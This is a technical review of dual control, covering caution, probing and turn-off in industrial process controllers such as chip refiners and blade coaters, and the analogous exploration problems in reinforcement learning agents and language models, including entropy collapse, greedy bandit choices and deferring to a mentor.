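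Results from real equipment are scarcer. Larsson, Rojas and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control with excitation (MPC-X)*, tested their controller extensively on an industrial depropanizer, a distillation column that separates propane from heavier hydrocarbons. They report that it identified high-quality models at low cost and performed better once updated with them. This shows that MPC can collect useful data during real production. But a conventional test would also have produced a new model, so the improvement after the update does not measure the benefit of optimising the excitation within MPC.

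## Deciding whether an industrial process needs a dual controller

Few dual controllers have run on production equipment. Four decades after Feldbaum's papers, Ismail (2001), in *On Dual Control and Adaptive Kalman Filtering with Applications in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, found very few reports of industrial use. The best-documented cases come from pulp and paper mills, where the gain of two processes can change sign during normal production.

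### Wood-chip refining

A chip refiner grinds wood chips into pulp between two grooved plates. Steam and fibre form a pad a few hundred micrometres thick between the plates, and this pad loads the drive motor. Pulp quality depends strongly on the energy each tonne of fibre receives. Most mills measure quality only every hour or two, so the controller instead regulates the motor load by adjusting the gap between the plates.

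In a wood chip refiner, closing the gap between the plates normally raises the motor load. If the gap becomes too small, the pad of pulp between the plates collapses, the load drops, and closing the gap further lowers it more. A controller with fixed settings responds to the low load by continuing to close the gap, which can bring the plates into contact. To rebuild the pad, the controller has to open the gap well past the point of collapse. A fixed lower limit on the gap is unreliable because the collapse point changes with plate wear and the wood supply. Wear and heat also distort the gap measurement.

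Dumont (1982), in *Self-tuning control of a chip refiner motor load*, tried a self-tuning regulator on an industrial refiner. This type of regulator applies certainty equivalence with continually updated estimates. According to Ismail, the regulator had some success but was too unreliable to run continuously without supervision. The main difficulty was adjusting how quickly the estimator discounted old data, because it had to track both slow wear and sudden collapses.

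Dumont and Åström (1988), in *Wood Chip Refiner Control*, compared passive adaptive control with fault detection, a suboptimal dual controller and other dual solutions. They tested these only in simulation, with white noise and no delay, although a typical refiner has a delay of about four seconds. They stressed the choice of cost function because, with an ordinary quadratic cost, a controller could learn the new sign of the gain and hold the load on target with a collapsed pad, which produces poor pulp.

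Ismail later used a cost of the kind they proposed. It adds the term ω e^(b − Δu) to the squared load error, where b is the gain, Δu is the change in the gap and ω is a weight. The gain is negative in normal operation and positive after a collapse. For a Gaussian belief with mean m and variance s, the expected value of this term is

ω e^(m + s/2 − Δu)

The penalty grows with uncertainty about the gain and shrinks when the controller opens the gap. When the gain estimate is uncertain, the controller therefore tends to open the gap, which is the safe direction. A separate term rewards lower gain variance, as in other cost-augmented controllers.

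Allison's thesis, *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load* (1994), combined a constrained certainty-equivalence controller with a longer prediction horizon and a cost term for probing. Its estimator ran several models in parallel to track both drift and jumps. *Dual Adaptive-Control of Chip Refiner Motor Load* (Allison and colleagues, 1995) reports mill trials of several combinations of estimator and controller on an industrial refiner. Probing helped significantly in identifying gain changes and helped prevent turn-off, and Allison and colleagues judged the dual controller worth the extra effort. However, a more conventional estimator might have been good enough.

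Two other improvements did not depend on probing. Retracting the plates by a variable distance worked better than retracting them by a fixed one, and recording the maximum load at the first collapse let the controller cap its later targets. Allison, Ciarniello and colleagues (1996) patented a related method, *Automatic refiner load control*, which adjusts the load target if the refiner spends too much time in the collapse region.

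Simpler designs competed with these controllers. Ismail describes one by Owen and co-authors. To avoid the complexity of adaptive control, they used a controller with fixed settings and injected a small probing signal. When a linear regression indicated a probable change of sign, the system disabled the controller and retracted the plates by a preset distance. Like a dual controller, this design detects a collapse, but it does not calculate how much to probe.

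*Industrial Implementation of Motor Load and Freeness Control of Chemimechanical Pulp Refiners* (Tessier and Broderick, 1997) describes a simpler two-stage strategy used on a different pulping process. It reduced the variation in freeness, a measure of how easily pulp drains, by more than 70% and energy use per tonne by 3.5%. These results cannot be compared directly with Allison's, but they show how much a mill can gain without a dual controller.

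### Paper coating

A blade coater spreads coating on a moving sheet with a flexible steel blade. Actuators across the width press on the blade, and the controller adjusts them to keep the coating even from edge to edge. An actuator's effect drifts as the blade wears and can change sign, sometimes at only some positions across the sheet. Ismail, Dumont and Backstrom (2003), in *Dual adaptive control of paper coating*, report that mills switch off automatic control when these changes make the loop unstable. The standard controller was therefore rarely on for more than half of the blade's life.

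Ismail tested a dual controller at a Scottish mill for two weeks. The controller used Wittenmark's reward for lower gain variance, with a second-order approximation that gave an explicit formula for the inputs. The coater had 35 actuators, and the controller made a decision every 12 seconds. The mill already used a Dahlin controller, a fixed-setting design for processes with delay. The table shows seven of the eight trials, and "spread" is twice the standard deviation of the coat weight across the sheet.

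| Trial | Situation | Result with the dual controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control after the Dahlin controller had switched off | Spread fell by about half |
| 2 | Dahlin controller working well | No significant improvement |
| 3 | Dahlin controller working, edges excluded | Spread fell after Ismail doubled the weight on information |
| 4 | Gains drifting from negative through zero to positive | Comparable to the Dahlin controller at first, much worse near zero gain |
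| 5 | Manual control with positive gains | Spread fell by more than 60% |
| 6 | Major disturbance during a start-up | Recovered after the Dahlin controller had done worse |
| 7 | Dual and Dahlin controllers used in turn | Spread rose under the Dahlin controller and fell under the dual one |

The dual controller's advantage over the Dahlin controller was clearest when the gain had changed sign, which the Dahlin controller could not handle. In trial 2, the Dahlin controller already kept the spread at about 0.26 grams per square metre, except at one edge. Ismail put the theoretical minimum at 0.19, so there was little left to improve.

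Only trial 3 gives direct evidence about probing. When the weight on information rose from 5,000 to 10,000, the controller identified the gain at one edge of the sheet and corrected an error there. This was a before-and-after comparison in a single run, and raising the weight to 20,000 in trial 4 brought no visible benefit. *On CD coat weight control* (Ismail, Dumont and Backstrom, 2001) had discussed an adaptive controller without deliberate probing, but the mill trials did not include one. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from tracking the gain, with or without probing.

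The mill crew asked to keep the controller after the trials. It ran for about two months, until the mill suspended it for lack of technical support and tuning guidelines. A commercial version was in development in 2001. Ismail thought mills would accept it only if it had fewer tuning parameters, clear guidelines and an interface for non-experts.

### Explanations for low use

The coating controller provides the most direct evidence on why a mill stopped using a dual controller. It had four cost weights, with initial settings from 0 to 5,000, and needed a noise model, the effect of each actuator on its neighbours and several limits on bending. Setting up the software took almost four months. Operators can learn to use a complicated controller, but someone has to retune it when the plant changes.

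Computing cost explains less than it may seem to. Dumont and Huzmezan, in their tutorial *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, call the exact dual problem intractable for most systems, and faster computers have not removed the growth in dimensions described earlier. But the coating controller ran on a PC. For a single constant gain, even an approximation to the long-horizon dual law fits on one line. In the notation of the running example, with β = m/√s and positive x and m, the formula in Dumont's lecture slides, *EECE 574*, becomes

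u = −(x/m)(β² − 0.56β)/(β² + 0.08β + 2.2) − 1.9/[√s(β⁴ + 1.7)]

For x = 1, m = 0.1 and s = 1, the fitted formula gives −0.91, about nine times the cautious input. The fit is rough. At m = 3 the formula gives −0.24, although the cautious input of −0.30 is almost optimal there. Still, when only one gain is uncertain, limited computing power is not a reason to omit probing. Ismail's refiner controller needed a numerical search every two seconds, which he listed as a disadvantage in 2001, but a current processor can evaluate a few hundred candidate inputs in a small fraction of that time.

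Plants may reject dual control because they are reluctant to disturb production, but these trials do not document that reason. Industry does accept some deliberate disturbances. Åström's retrospective lecture *Adaptive Control* (2018) counts more than 100,000 controllers with relay auto-tuning. This method sets the parameters of a PID controller, the standard industrial controller, which acts on the present error, its accumulated value and its rate of change. A relay temporarily switches the input between two levels, a distance d above and below its normal value, which makes the output oscillate with amplitude a. The gain at which ordinary feedback would sustain the oscillation is approximately 4d/(πa). The tuner calculates the controller settings from this gain and the oscillation's period, and the test ends. An operator can choose when to run the test and how large a disturbance to allow,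 which is harder with a controller that determines when to probe.

The lack of guarantees also explains less than it first appears to. Åström lists a known gain sign among the conditions of a 1980 convergence proof for self-tuning regulators. Refiners and coaters don't meet this condition, so the proof is no reason to prefer a self-tuner there. Ismail's refiner controller could not guarantee that the pad would never collapse either. He notes that strict limits could prevent collapses but would have to be conservative, which would reduce performance somewhat. Safety worries have better support in aviation, where an adaptive flight control system began to oscillate during the fatal X-15 crash of 1967, although that system was not a dual controller.

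Simpler methods have well-documented successes. Åström describes a self-tuner that took about 35 lines of code and raised the power used by an ore crusher from 170 to 200 kilowatts. Other self-tuners controlled paper machines and steered tankers. His lecture illustrates dual control with an integrator of unknown gain and names no industrial plant that uses dual control. Dumont's *System Identification and Adaptive Control in Papermaking* (1989) also reports successful self-tuning applications. Gough, Kovac and colleagues applied a predictive adaptive controller to steam pressure, pulp consistency and paper brightness at a newsprint mill (*Advanced Predictive Adaptive Control of Steam Header Pressure*).

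When the plant changes with a measurable condition, such as machine speed, gain scheduling is simpler still. The controller looks up its settings according to that measurement. Dumont and Huzmezan say that gain scheduling eventually solved the flight control problem that had started research on adaptive control. They recommend the simplest technique that meets the specification, and adaptation only if no fixed controller gives an acceptable compromise between robustness and performance.

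Plant tests can also be automatic. *Machine Direction Adaptive Control* combines a detector for errors in the controller's model with input design and identification during closed-loop operation. Its experiments used a paper machine simulator, so they don't show how the method would be received in mills. As in the reactor study with triggered test steps, the method doesn't have to apply a test signal to the plant all the time.

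The remaining explanation is that probing helps only a narrow class of processes. Ismail repeats two such cases from Wittenmark. One is a short task with poor initial estimates, such as controlling a patient's blood pressure after surgery, which typically lasts fewer than 200 samples. The other is a process whose parameters change quickly and may change sign. The coating trials fit this explanation, because the dual controller brought no significant benefit while the well-tuned Dahlin controller was working. The evidence suggests that simpler methods are adequate for most plants, and that lack of support can stop the use of a dual controller even on a plant that needs one.

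### Questions to ask before choosing a controller

An engineer can answer the following questions in order and stop when a simpler method is good enough.

1. **Does the gain drift or change sign?** If it is practically constant, one identification test or an auto-tuner will do. If it follows a measurable condition, gain scheduling is the natural choice. Slow drift calls only for repeated tests. Suppose the gain in the running example is known to be 0.5 and then drifts with a variance of 0.00001 per step. Without any new data, its standard deviation takes about 2,800 steps to reach a third of 0.5. At 12 seconds per step, that is about nine hours. Fast, unpredictable drift or a possible change of sign leads to the next question.

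2. **Does normal operation excite the process enough?** The engineer can run an estimator on live data without letting it control the plant, as Ismail's software allowed. If the gain variance settles at an acceptable level even in quiet periods, a supervised self-tuner may be sufficient. The supervisor can stop adaptation when the data are poor and return to safe settings when control deteriorates. It is also worth checking the estimates against a few step tests, since a reported variance can be wrong. In Ismail's six comparisons, every estimated gain had the right sign, but the sizes differed from the test results by up to two thirds. Adequate excitation under the present controller does not guarantee it under a cautious one, which may apply much smaller inputs.

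3. **What does a test signal cost?** In the running example with a gain of 0.5, a permanent binary signal of amplitude 0.5 raises the mean squared state by only about 6%. If that is acceptable, an input floor or a triggered test is easier to maintain than an optimised dual controller. The cost may depend on direction, as on a refiner, where opening the gap is much safer than closing it. If even a small test could cause damage, the engineer should look for another sensor or a safer operating point. Optimised probing is most attractive when tests are expensive but tolerable, because their timing and size then matter.

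4. **How long will the controller use what it learns?** In the running example with x = 0, m = 0.5 and s = 1, an input of 1 adds 1.25 to the expected squared next state. If later deviations have a size of about 1 and normal operation provides no other information, the better estimate saves about 0.2 per correction. The probe therefore pays for itself after six or seven corrections. A long task with a constant gain favours a test at the beginning, while a drifting gain limits how long the result remains useful. For a short task with poor estimates, the engineer can plot the caution and probing parts of the cost and then simulate a cautious and a dual controller.

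5. **What happens if learning stops?** In the stable example described earlier, turn-off raised the output variance only from 1 to 1.33, so an alarm and an occasional test may be enough. On a coater, the result may be hours of uneven paper. On a refiner, a controller that misses a change of sign can drive the plates together. A dual controller is worth considering there, but it needs an independent way to retract the plates, because its own estimate may be wrong when the pad collapses. The mill also needs someone who can retune the controller after the engineers who installed it have left.

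## Caution, probing and turn-off in reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Training then adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to increase the total reward. The agent's actions also determine which data it gets, so it faces a version of Feldbaum's problem. According to *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), dual control is distinctive because it explicitly values exploration by its effect on future uncertainty and performance. Many reinforcement learning agents explore without such a calculation, and some hardly explore.

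Too little exploration is not always turn-off. A real analogue has three parts:

1. Uncertainty about the environment makes the agent reduce or avoid an action.
2. The reduced action provides less information about the thing the agent is unsure of.
3. The uncertainty therefore persists.

This distinction affects the remedy. An agent that holds back because it is unsure needs a safer source of information or a reason to accept the risk, while one that repeats its first success without weighing the alternatives needs a reason to vary its behaviour.

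### Penalties for uncertainty

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A has given an average reward of 0.5 over thousands of trials. Option B has given an average reward of 0.6, but over only three trials. Single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of B's average is 0.29. If the designer subtracts one standard error from each average to discourage risky choices, B scores 0.31 and A scores almost 0.5. The agent chooses A, learns nothing about B and faces the same scores at the next choice.

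This agent meets the criterion for turn-off, and it is harder to bring out of turn-off than a cautious controller on an integrator, where disturbances build up until the controller has to act. The agent won't try B again unless A's average falls below 0.31. If it knew nothing else about B, tried B 25 more times and then kept the option with the better average, it could expect a reward of about 0.67 per choice afterwards instead of 0.5.

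The same penalty does not cause turn-off while an agent learns from a fixed set of records, because its preference for A cannot change them. Pessimism is then a reasonable protection, since B's early results may have been lucky. Turn-off can occur once the agent begins to act and its designers retrain it on the new data, because after ten thousand more choices of A, the records still contain only three trials of B.

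In the running example, a penalty of this kind makes a cautious controller more cautious still. Suppose the controller adds λ times the variance caused by the unknown gain, s u², to its expected cost. The law becomes

u = −m x/(m² + (1 + λ)s)

This is the innovations controller with a weight of −λ, so it penalises information instead of rewarding it. With m = 0.1, s = 1, x = 1 and λ = 1, the input shrinks from −0.099 to −0.050. With drift of 0.02 per step, the deviation that restarts learning doubles from 1.44 to 2.87.

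### Control as inference

Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, treat control as an estimation problem. Their method turns a cost C into a likelihood proportional to exp(−αC), so that lower-cost trajectories are more likely, and then infers the inputs. The feedback gain shrinks as uncertainty about the state grows. Watson and colleagues compare this effect to turn-off. They call it detrimental in dual control, which depends on active learning, but useful in model-based reinforcement learning, where it stops the optimiser from exploiting errors in a learned model.

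Uncertainty reduces the action here, but a smaller action does not always bring less information. In a known linear plant with noisy measurements, the variance of the state estimate is the same for every input. Smaller actions can keep uncertainty high, and so lead to turn-off, only if the uncertainty comes from a learned model that the agent keeps updating with its own data. The swing-up experiments of Watson and colleagues, with simulated pendulums and carts, test trajectory planning rather than this kind of learning. They support the claim that uncertainty reduces the action but do not demonstrate turn-off.

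Watson and colleagues also present risk-averse control as a counter to the effect. The objective replaces the expected cost with −(1/σ) log E[exp(−σC)], where a negative σ means risk aversion. For the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + e(k), with a cost of half the squared next state plus half the squared input, a risk-neutral controller applies −0.5x. With σ = 0.5 the input weakens to −0.4x, and with σ = −0.5 it strengthens to −0.67x. At σ = −1 the objective is infinite for every input, an example of the numerical brittleness they acknowledge.

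When the gain is unknown, the benefit of risk aversion reverses, and it can make turn-off worse. Engineers coined the term "turn-off" for this case. In the running example with m = 0.1, s = 1 and x = 1, setting σ = −0.5 halves the cautious input from −0.099 to −0.050, because a larger input makes the next state more variable.

### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Policy entropy measures how spread out the token distribution is, and it is zero if the model always picks the same token. During training, entropy often falls quickly to near zero, which is called entropy collapse.

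Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures exceeded 90%. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, saw a faster fall in a model with 7 billion parameters. Its entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

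Entropy also falls in agents that use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Small changes per token add up over a long text. If every token had the stated entropy independently of the others, a 100-token passage would have the equivalent of about 150 million equally likely versions at the start of the 250 steps and about 1,100 at the end.

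Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to how training changes probabilities. Rewarding a choice that is already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. For example, a model that uses one method 90% of the time and another 10% has an entropy of 0.33 over the two methods. Training the common method up to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20, while training the rare method up to 20% raises it to 0.50. In their experiments, rewards mostly went to choices that were already likely, so entropy kept falling.

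This narrowing reduces information. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With eight independent answers, a method the model uses 10% of the time is absent from 43% of groups, and one it uses 1% of the time is absent from 92%. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

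However, entropy collapse fails the first step of the test for turn-off, because the update contains no estimate of how uncertain the rare method's value is. The model therefore does not avoid that method as a hedge. It is more like the least-squares rule that settles on a wrong input after an unlucky start. Entropy also measures variation in behaviour, not uncertainty about the world. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) associates more severe collapse with worse calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A collapsed model may be confident and wrong, unlike a turned-off controller, which typically has a large estimated variance.

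It is harder to establish whether the loss of entropy limits performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula R = b − a exp(H), where R is the validation score and H the entropy. Using data from the first 36 steps, they predicted the scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. But two quantities that both level off during training can fit such a curve even if neither causes the other. Cui and colleagues also say the relationship may not be universal.

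Experiments that change the entropy provide stronger evidence. Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that act on tokens that combine high probability with high reward. Clip-Cov drops the updates for a small random share of them, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to the tokens where this link is strongest. An earlier remedy, Clip-higher, relaxes the limit on how much one update may raise a token's probability. The results below are for a model with 32 billion parameters and come from verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for training software. AIME is a mathematics competition.

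| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov raised the average by 6.4 points, compared with 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters. The AIME 2024 test has only 30 problems, so the 15-point gain there is four or five problems, and the simpler Clip-higher achieved most of it. The remedies also change the updates in ways besides preserving entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that the method of Cui and colleagues relies on a distorted estimate of entropy change and over-penalises some tokens that are useful for exploration. The results make it likely that GRPO stopped exploring too early, but they do not show that loss of entropy was the cause.

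### Greedy choices by language-model agents

A trained language model can also explore too little during a task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options (arms) with unknown average rewards. With 10 arms and 50 choices, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning before each choice, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 arms, the largest models tried 45%. The number of arms tried hardly grew after the first ten choices.

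Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to follow the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms with fewer trials, so the rule favours uncertain arms. The model identified the right arm in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

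This suggests greed rather than hedging, but choices alone cannot settle the matter because a hedging agent would also prefer familiar arms. A more direct experiment would offer two arms with the same average reward, one based on 3 trials and the other on 30. A hedging agent would favour the arm with 30 trials, while a purely greedy agent would have no preference. The experiment would not work with the smallest Gemma2 model, which tends to repeat the most frequent action in its record regardless of reward. It did so in up to 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the largest model.

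Acting greedily can also be appropriate when little time remains. Trying each of 20 arms once uses 40% of a task with 50 choices. In that setting, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short task.

These experiments covered only small and medium-sized models. Schmied and colleagues expect the findings to carry over to larger ones but consider research on frontier models important. Trying an arm in a bandit problem is also harmless, so we can learn little from the results about how an agent weighs a dangerous experiment.

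### Remedies and their counterparts in control

An agent that takes a random action on a small share of steps resembles a controller with a perturbation signal, except in tasks where only a long sequence of actions provides any information. Suppose a reward lies ten correct moves away, each move is a choice between two actions, and the agent currently prefers the wrong one each time. If it picks at random on 10% of steps, it makes each correct move with probability 5%, so the probability of ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. In the running example, by contrast, every nonzero input provides some information about the gain.

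Rewarding entropy during training also spreads actions out at random. Xu and colleagues criticise this method because it raises entropy indiscriminately and the entropy reward can outweigh the task reward. Their alternative rescales the updates so that those that raise entropy balance those that lower it. If the updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and raise it by 1, the method multiplies the entropy-lowering updates by 0.5 and the entropy-raising updates by 1.5, so that each group contributes 1.5. They report that it had the best results of the methods they compared, on two base models and six mathematics benchmarks.

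*PAEC* (2026) objects instead that a uniform bonus encourages exploration at tokens that don't affect how the reasoning continues. It penalises low entropy only at positions where a choice is likely to matter, much as Rantzer's controller explores in the directions that past inputs covered least. *STARE* (2026) uses feedback to hold entropy near a target, which resembles an input floor. But an input floor limits the gain variance, because an input of known size provides a known amount of information. An entropy target guarantees no such limit, because a model can keep its entropy up by varying its wording while applying the same wrong method every time.

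A training method can also increase exploration only when there is evidence of trouble, as with triggered test signals in model predictive control. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, declares a collapse only if entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped improving. Requiring both conditions avoids disturbing a model whose entropy is falling because it is getting better. When it detects a collapse, *Long-MDR* returns to an earlier version of the model and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The method has no counterpart in most physical plants because a mill, for example, cannot return a refiner to its state before a collapse.

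Exploration bonuses correspond to the information term in a cost-augmented controller. When Schmied and colleagues trained a Gemma2 model on bandits with an added reward of 1 for each untried action, the share of arms it tried rose from 50% to 70%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes similar methods for reasoning models, which favor rare answers. Such bonuses measure novelty, not the value of what the agent will learn. A bonus for first trying an arm disappears after one noisy reward, which may leave the arm's average highly uncertain. A bonus can also reward the agent for gaining irrelevant knowledge, as in the cart experiments by Klenske and Hennig. Because the bonus for untried actions acts during training, the finished agent explores as it learned to, without recalculating whether exploration is worthwhile in the task at hand.

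In the same experiments, the simpler step of having the agent try every arm once at the start gave the largest improvement. This is like running an identification experiment before control begins. The largest Gemma2 model then performed almost as well as UCB, so its main weakness was in gathering information rather than using it.

Planning over beliefs is the direct counterpart of optimal dual control. Suppose option A succeeds with a known probability of 0.4. Option B has failed in its only trial, and the agent initially considered all success rates equally likely, so B's expected success rate is now 1/3. A greedy agent would never try B again. Trying B once more lowers the expected reward for that choice by 0.067, but with probability 1/3 it succeeds, which raises B's expected rate to 1/2, or 0.1 more than A's. The trial therefore adds at least 0.033 to the expected reward of each later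 choice, so it is worthwhile if three or more choices follow.

Heavy computation limits this kind of planning, as it limits exact dual control. A language-model agent can also fail to base its choices on the probabilities it writes down, as the UCB experiment showed. Planning over stated beliefs improves such an agent only if the beliefs are reasonably accurate and the agent acts on the plan.

### Asking, testing and deferring

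The controllers in the running example can learn about the gain only by applying an input, but many software agents have other sources of information. Suppose an agent has to free disk space and is 90% sure that nobody uses a certain folder. Its reward is 1 for deleting an unused folder and −50 for deleting one that somebody needs. Asking a person who knows the answer reduces the reward by 0.2. The agent can also disable the folder for a week before deleting it. If somebody needs the folder, this reduces the reward by 2, and there is a 95% chance that the person notices in time.

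| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete the folder at once | −4.1 |
| Leave it alone | 0 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0.70 |
| Disable it for a week, then delete it if nobody complains | 0.46 |

An agent that can only delete the folder or leave it should leave it. It then learns nothing and will be just as uncertain the next time, which is called turn-off. Asking whether anybody uses the folder lets the agent learn without taking a large action, so it can remain cautious about deletion. With these losses, asking is better than deleting immediately whenever the chance that somebody uses the folder exceeds 0.4%. Below that, the interruption outweighs the risk of deletion.

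The value of each source depends on its reliability. If the person gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the value of asking falls from 0.70 to about 0.41. If users notice a disabled folder only 80% of the time, the reversible test has an expected value of −0.26 and is worse than doing nothing. The test is reversible only if someone notices the problem before the agent makes the change permanent.

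Deferring to a person goes further than asking, because the person chooses the action. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent that can defer. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. At every step, it takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.

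Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all of them. A new action is worth 0 in the third model and 0.9 in the others. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three models and chooses the familiar action. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first two and chooses the new one. Greater pessimism can thus lead the agent to reject an action because of a less likely danger.

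On its own, such an agent could avoid the new action forever and never find out whether the third model is right. Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At every step, the agent draws a possible world and a possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. For instance, if the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.4 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring.

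Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more often because the mentor tries both.

The safety result covers events that have never happened, including disasters nobody has thought to define. For any such event within certain complexity limits, the agent considers a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, this model predicts every observation as well as the true model does. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it in its set of models, and avoids the event or lets the mentor decide.

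Under the test for turn-off, the agent's uncertainty about unprecedented events persists by design. This is an advantage if the event is a catastrophe but a loss if it is a new medical treatment or a better way to run a plant, because the proof applies to good and bad events alike. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take falls to zero, so the effects of such actions may remain unknown.

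The case for accepting this ignorance is strongest when mistakes are irreversible. Cohen and Hutter point out that some robust methods require approximate knowledge of every transition in the environment, which an agent could gain only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid. Minimax results such as Ho's also include problems where an initial probe can only raise the worst-case cost. However, Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier empirical study in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

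Their own guarantees are also far from practical use. The agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and the performance results hold only in the limit. The safety bound can also require extreme pessimism. If the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1% and the model with the catastrophe a hundredth of that, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999. A long period under the mentor's control can ease this requirement by making the true model more probable before the agent takes over.

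A mentor can supply excitation in an ordinary control problem too. In the running example with drift of 0.02 per step, suppose an operator applies an input of size 1 at every tenth step and the controller applies nothing in between. The gain variance then stays between about 0.38 and 0.56 instead of growing without limit. If the operator intervenes less often over time, the controller has to provide more of the excitation itself, or the variance will rise again.
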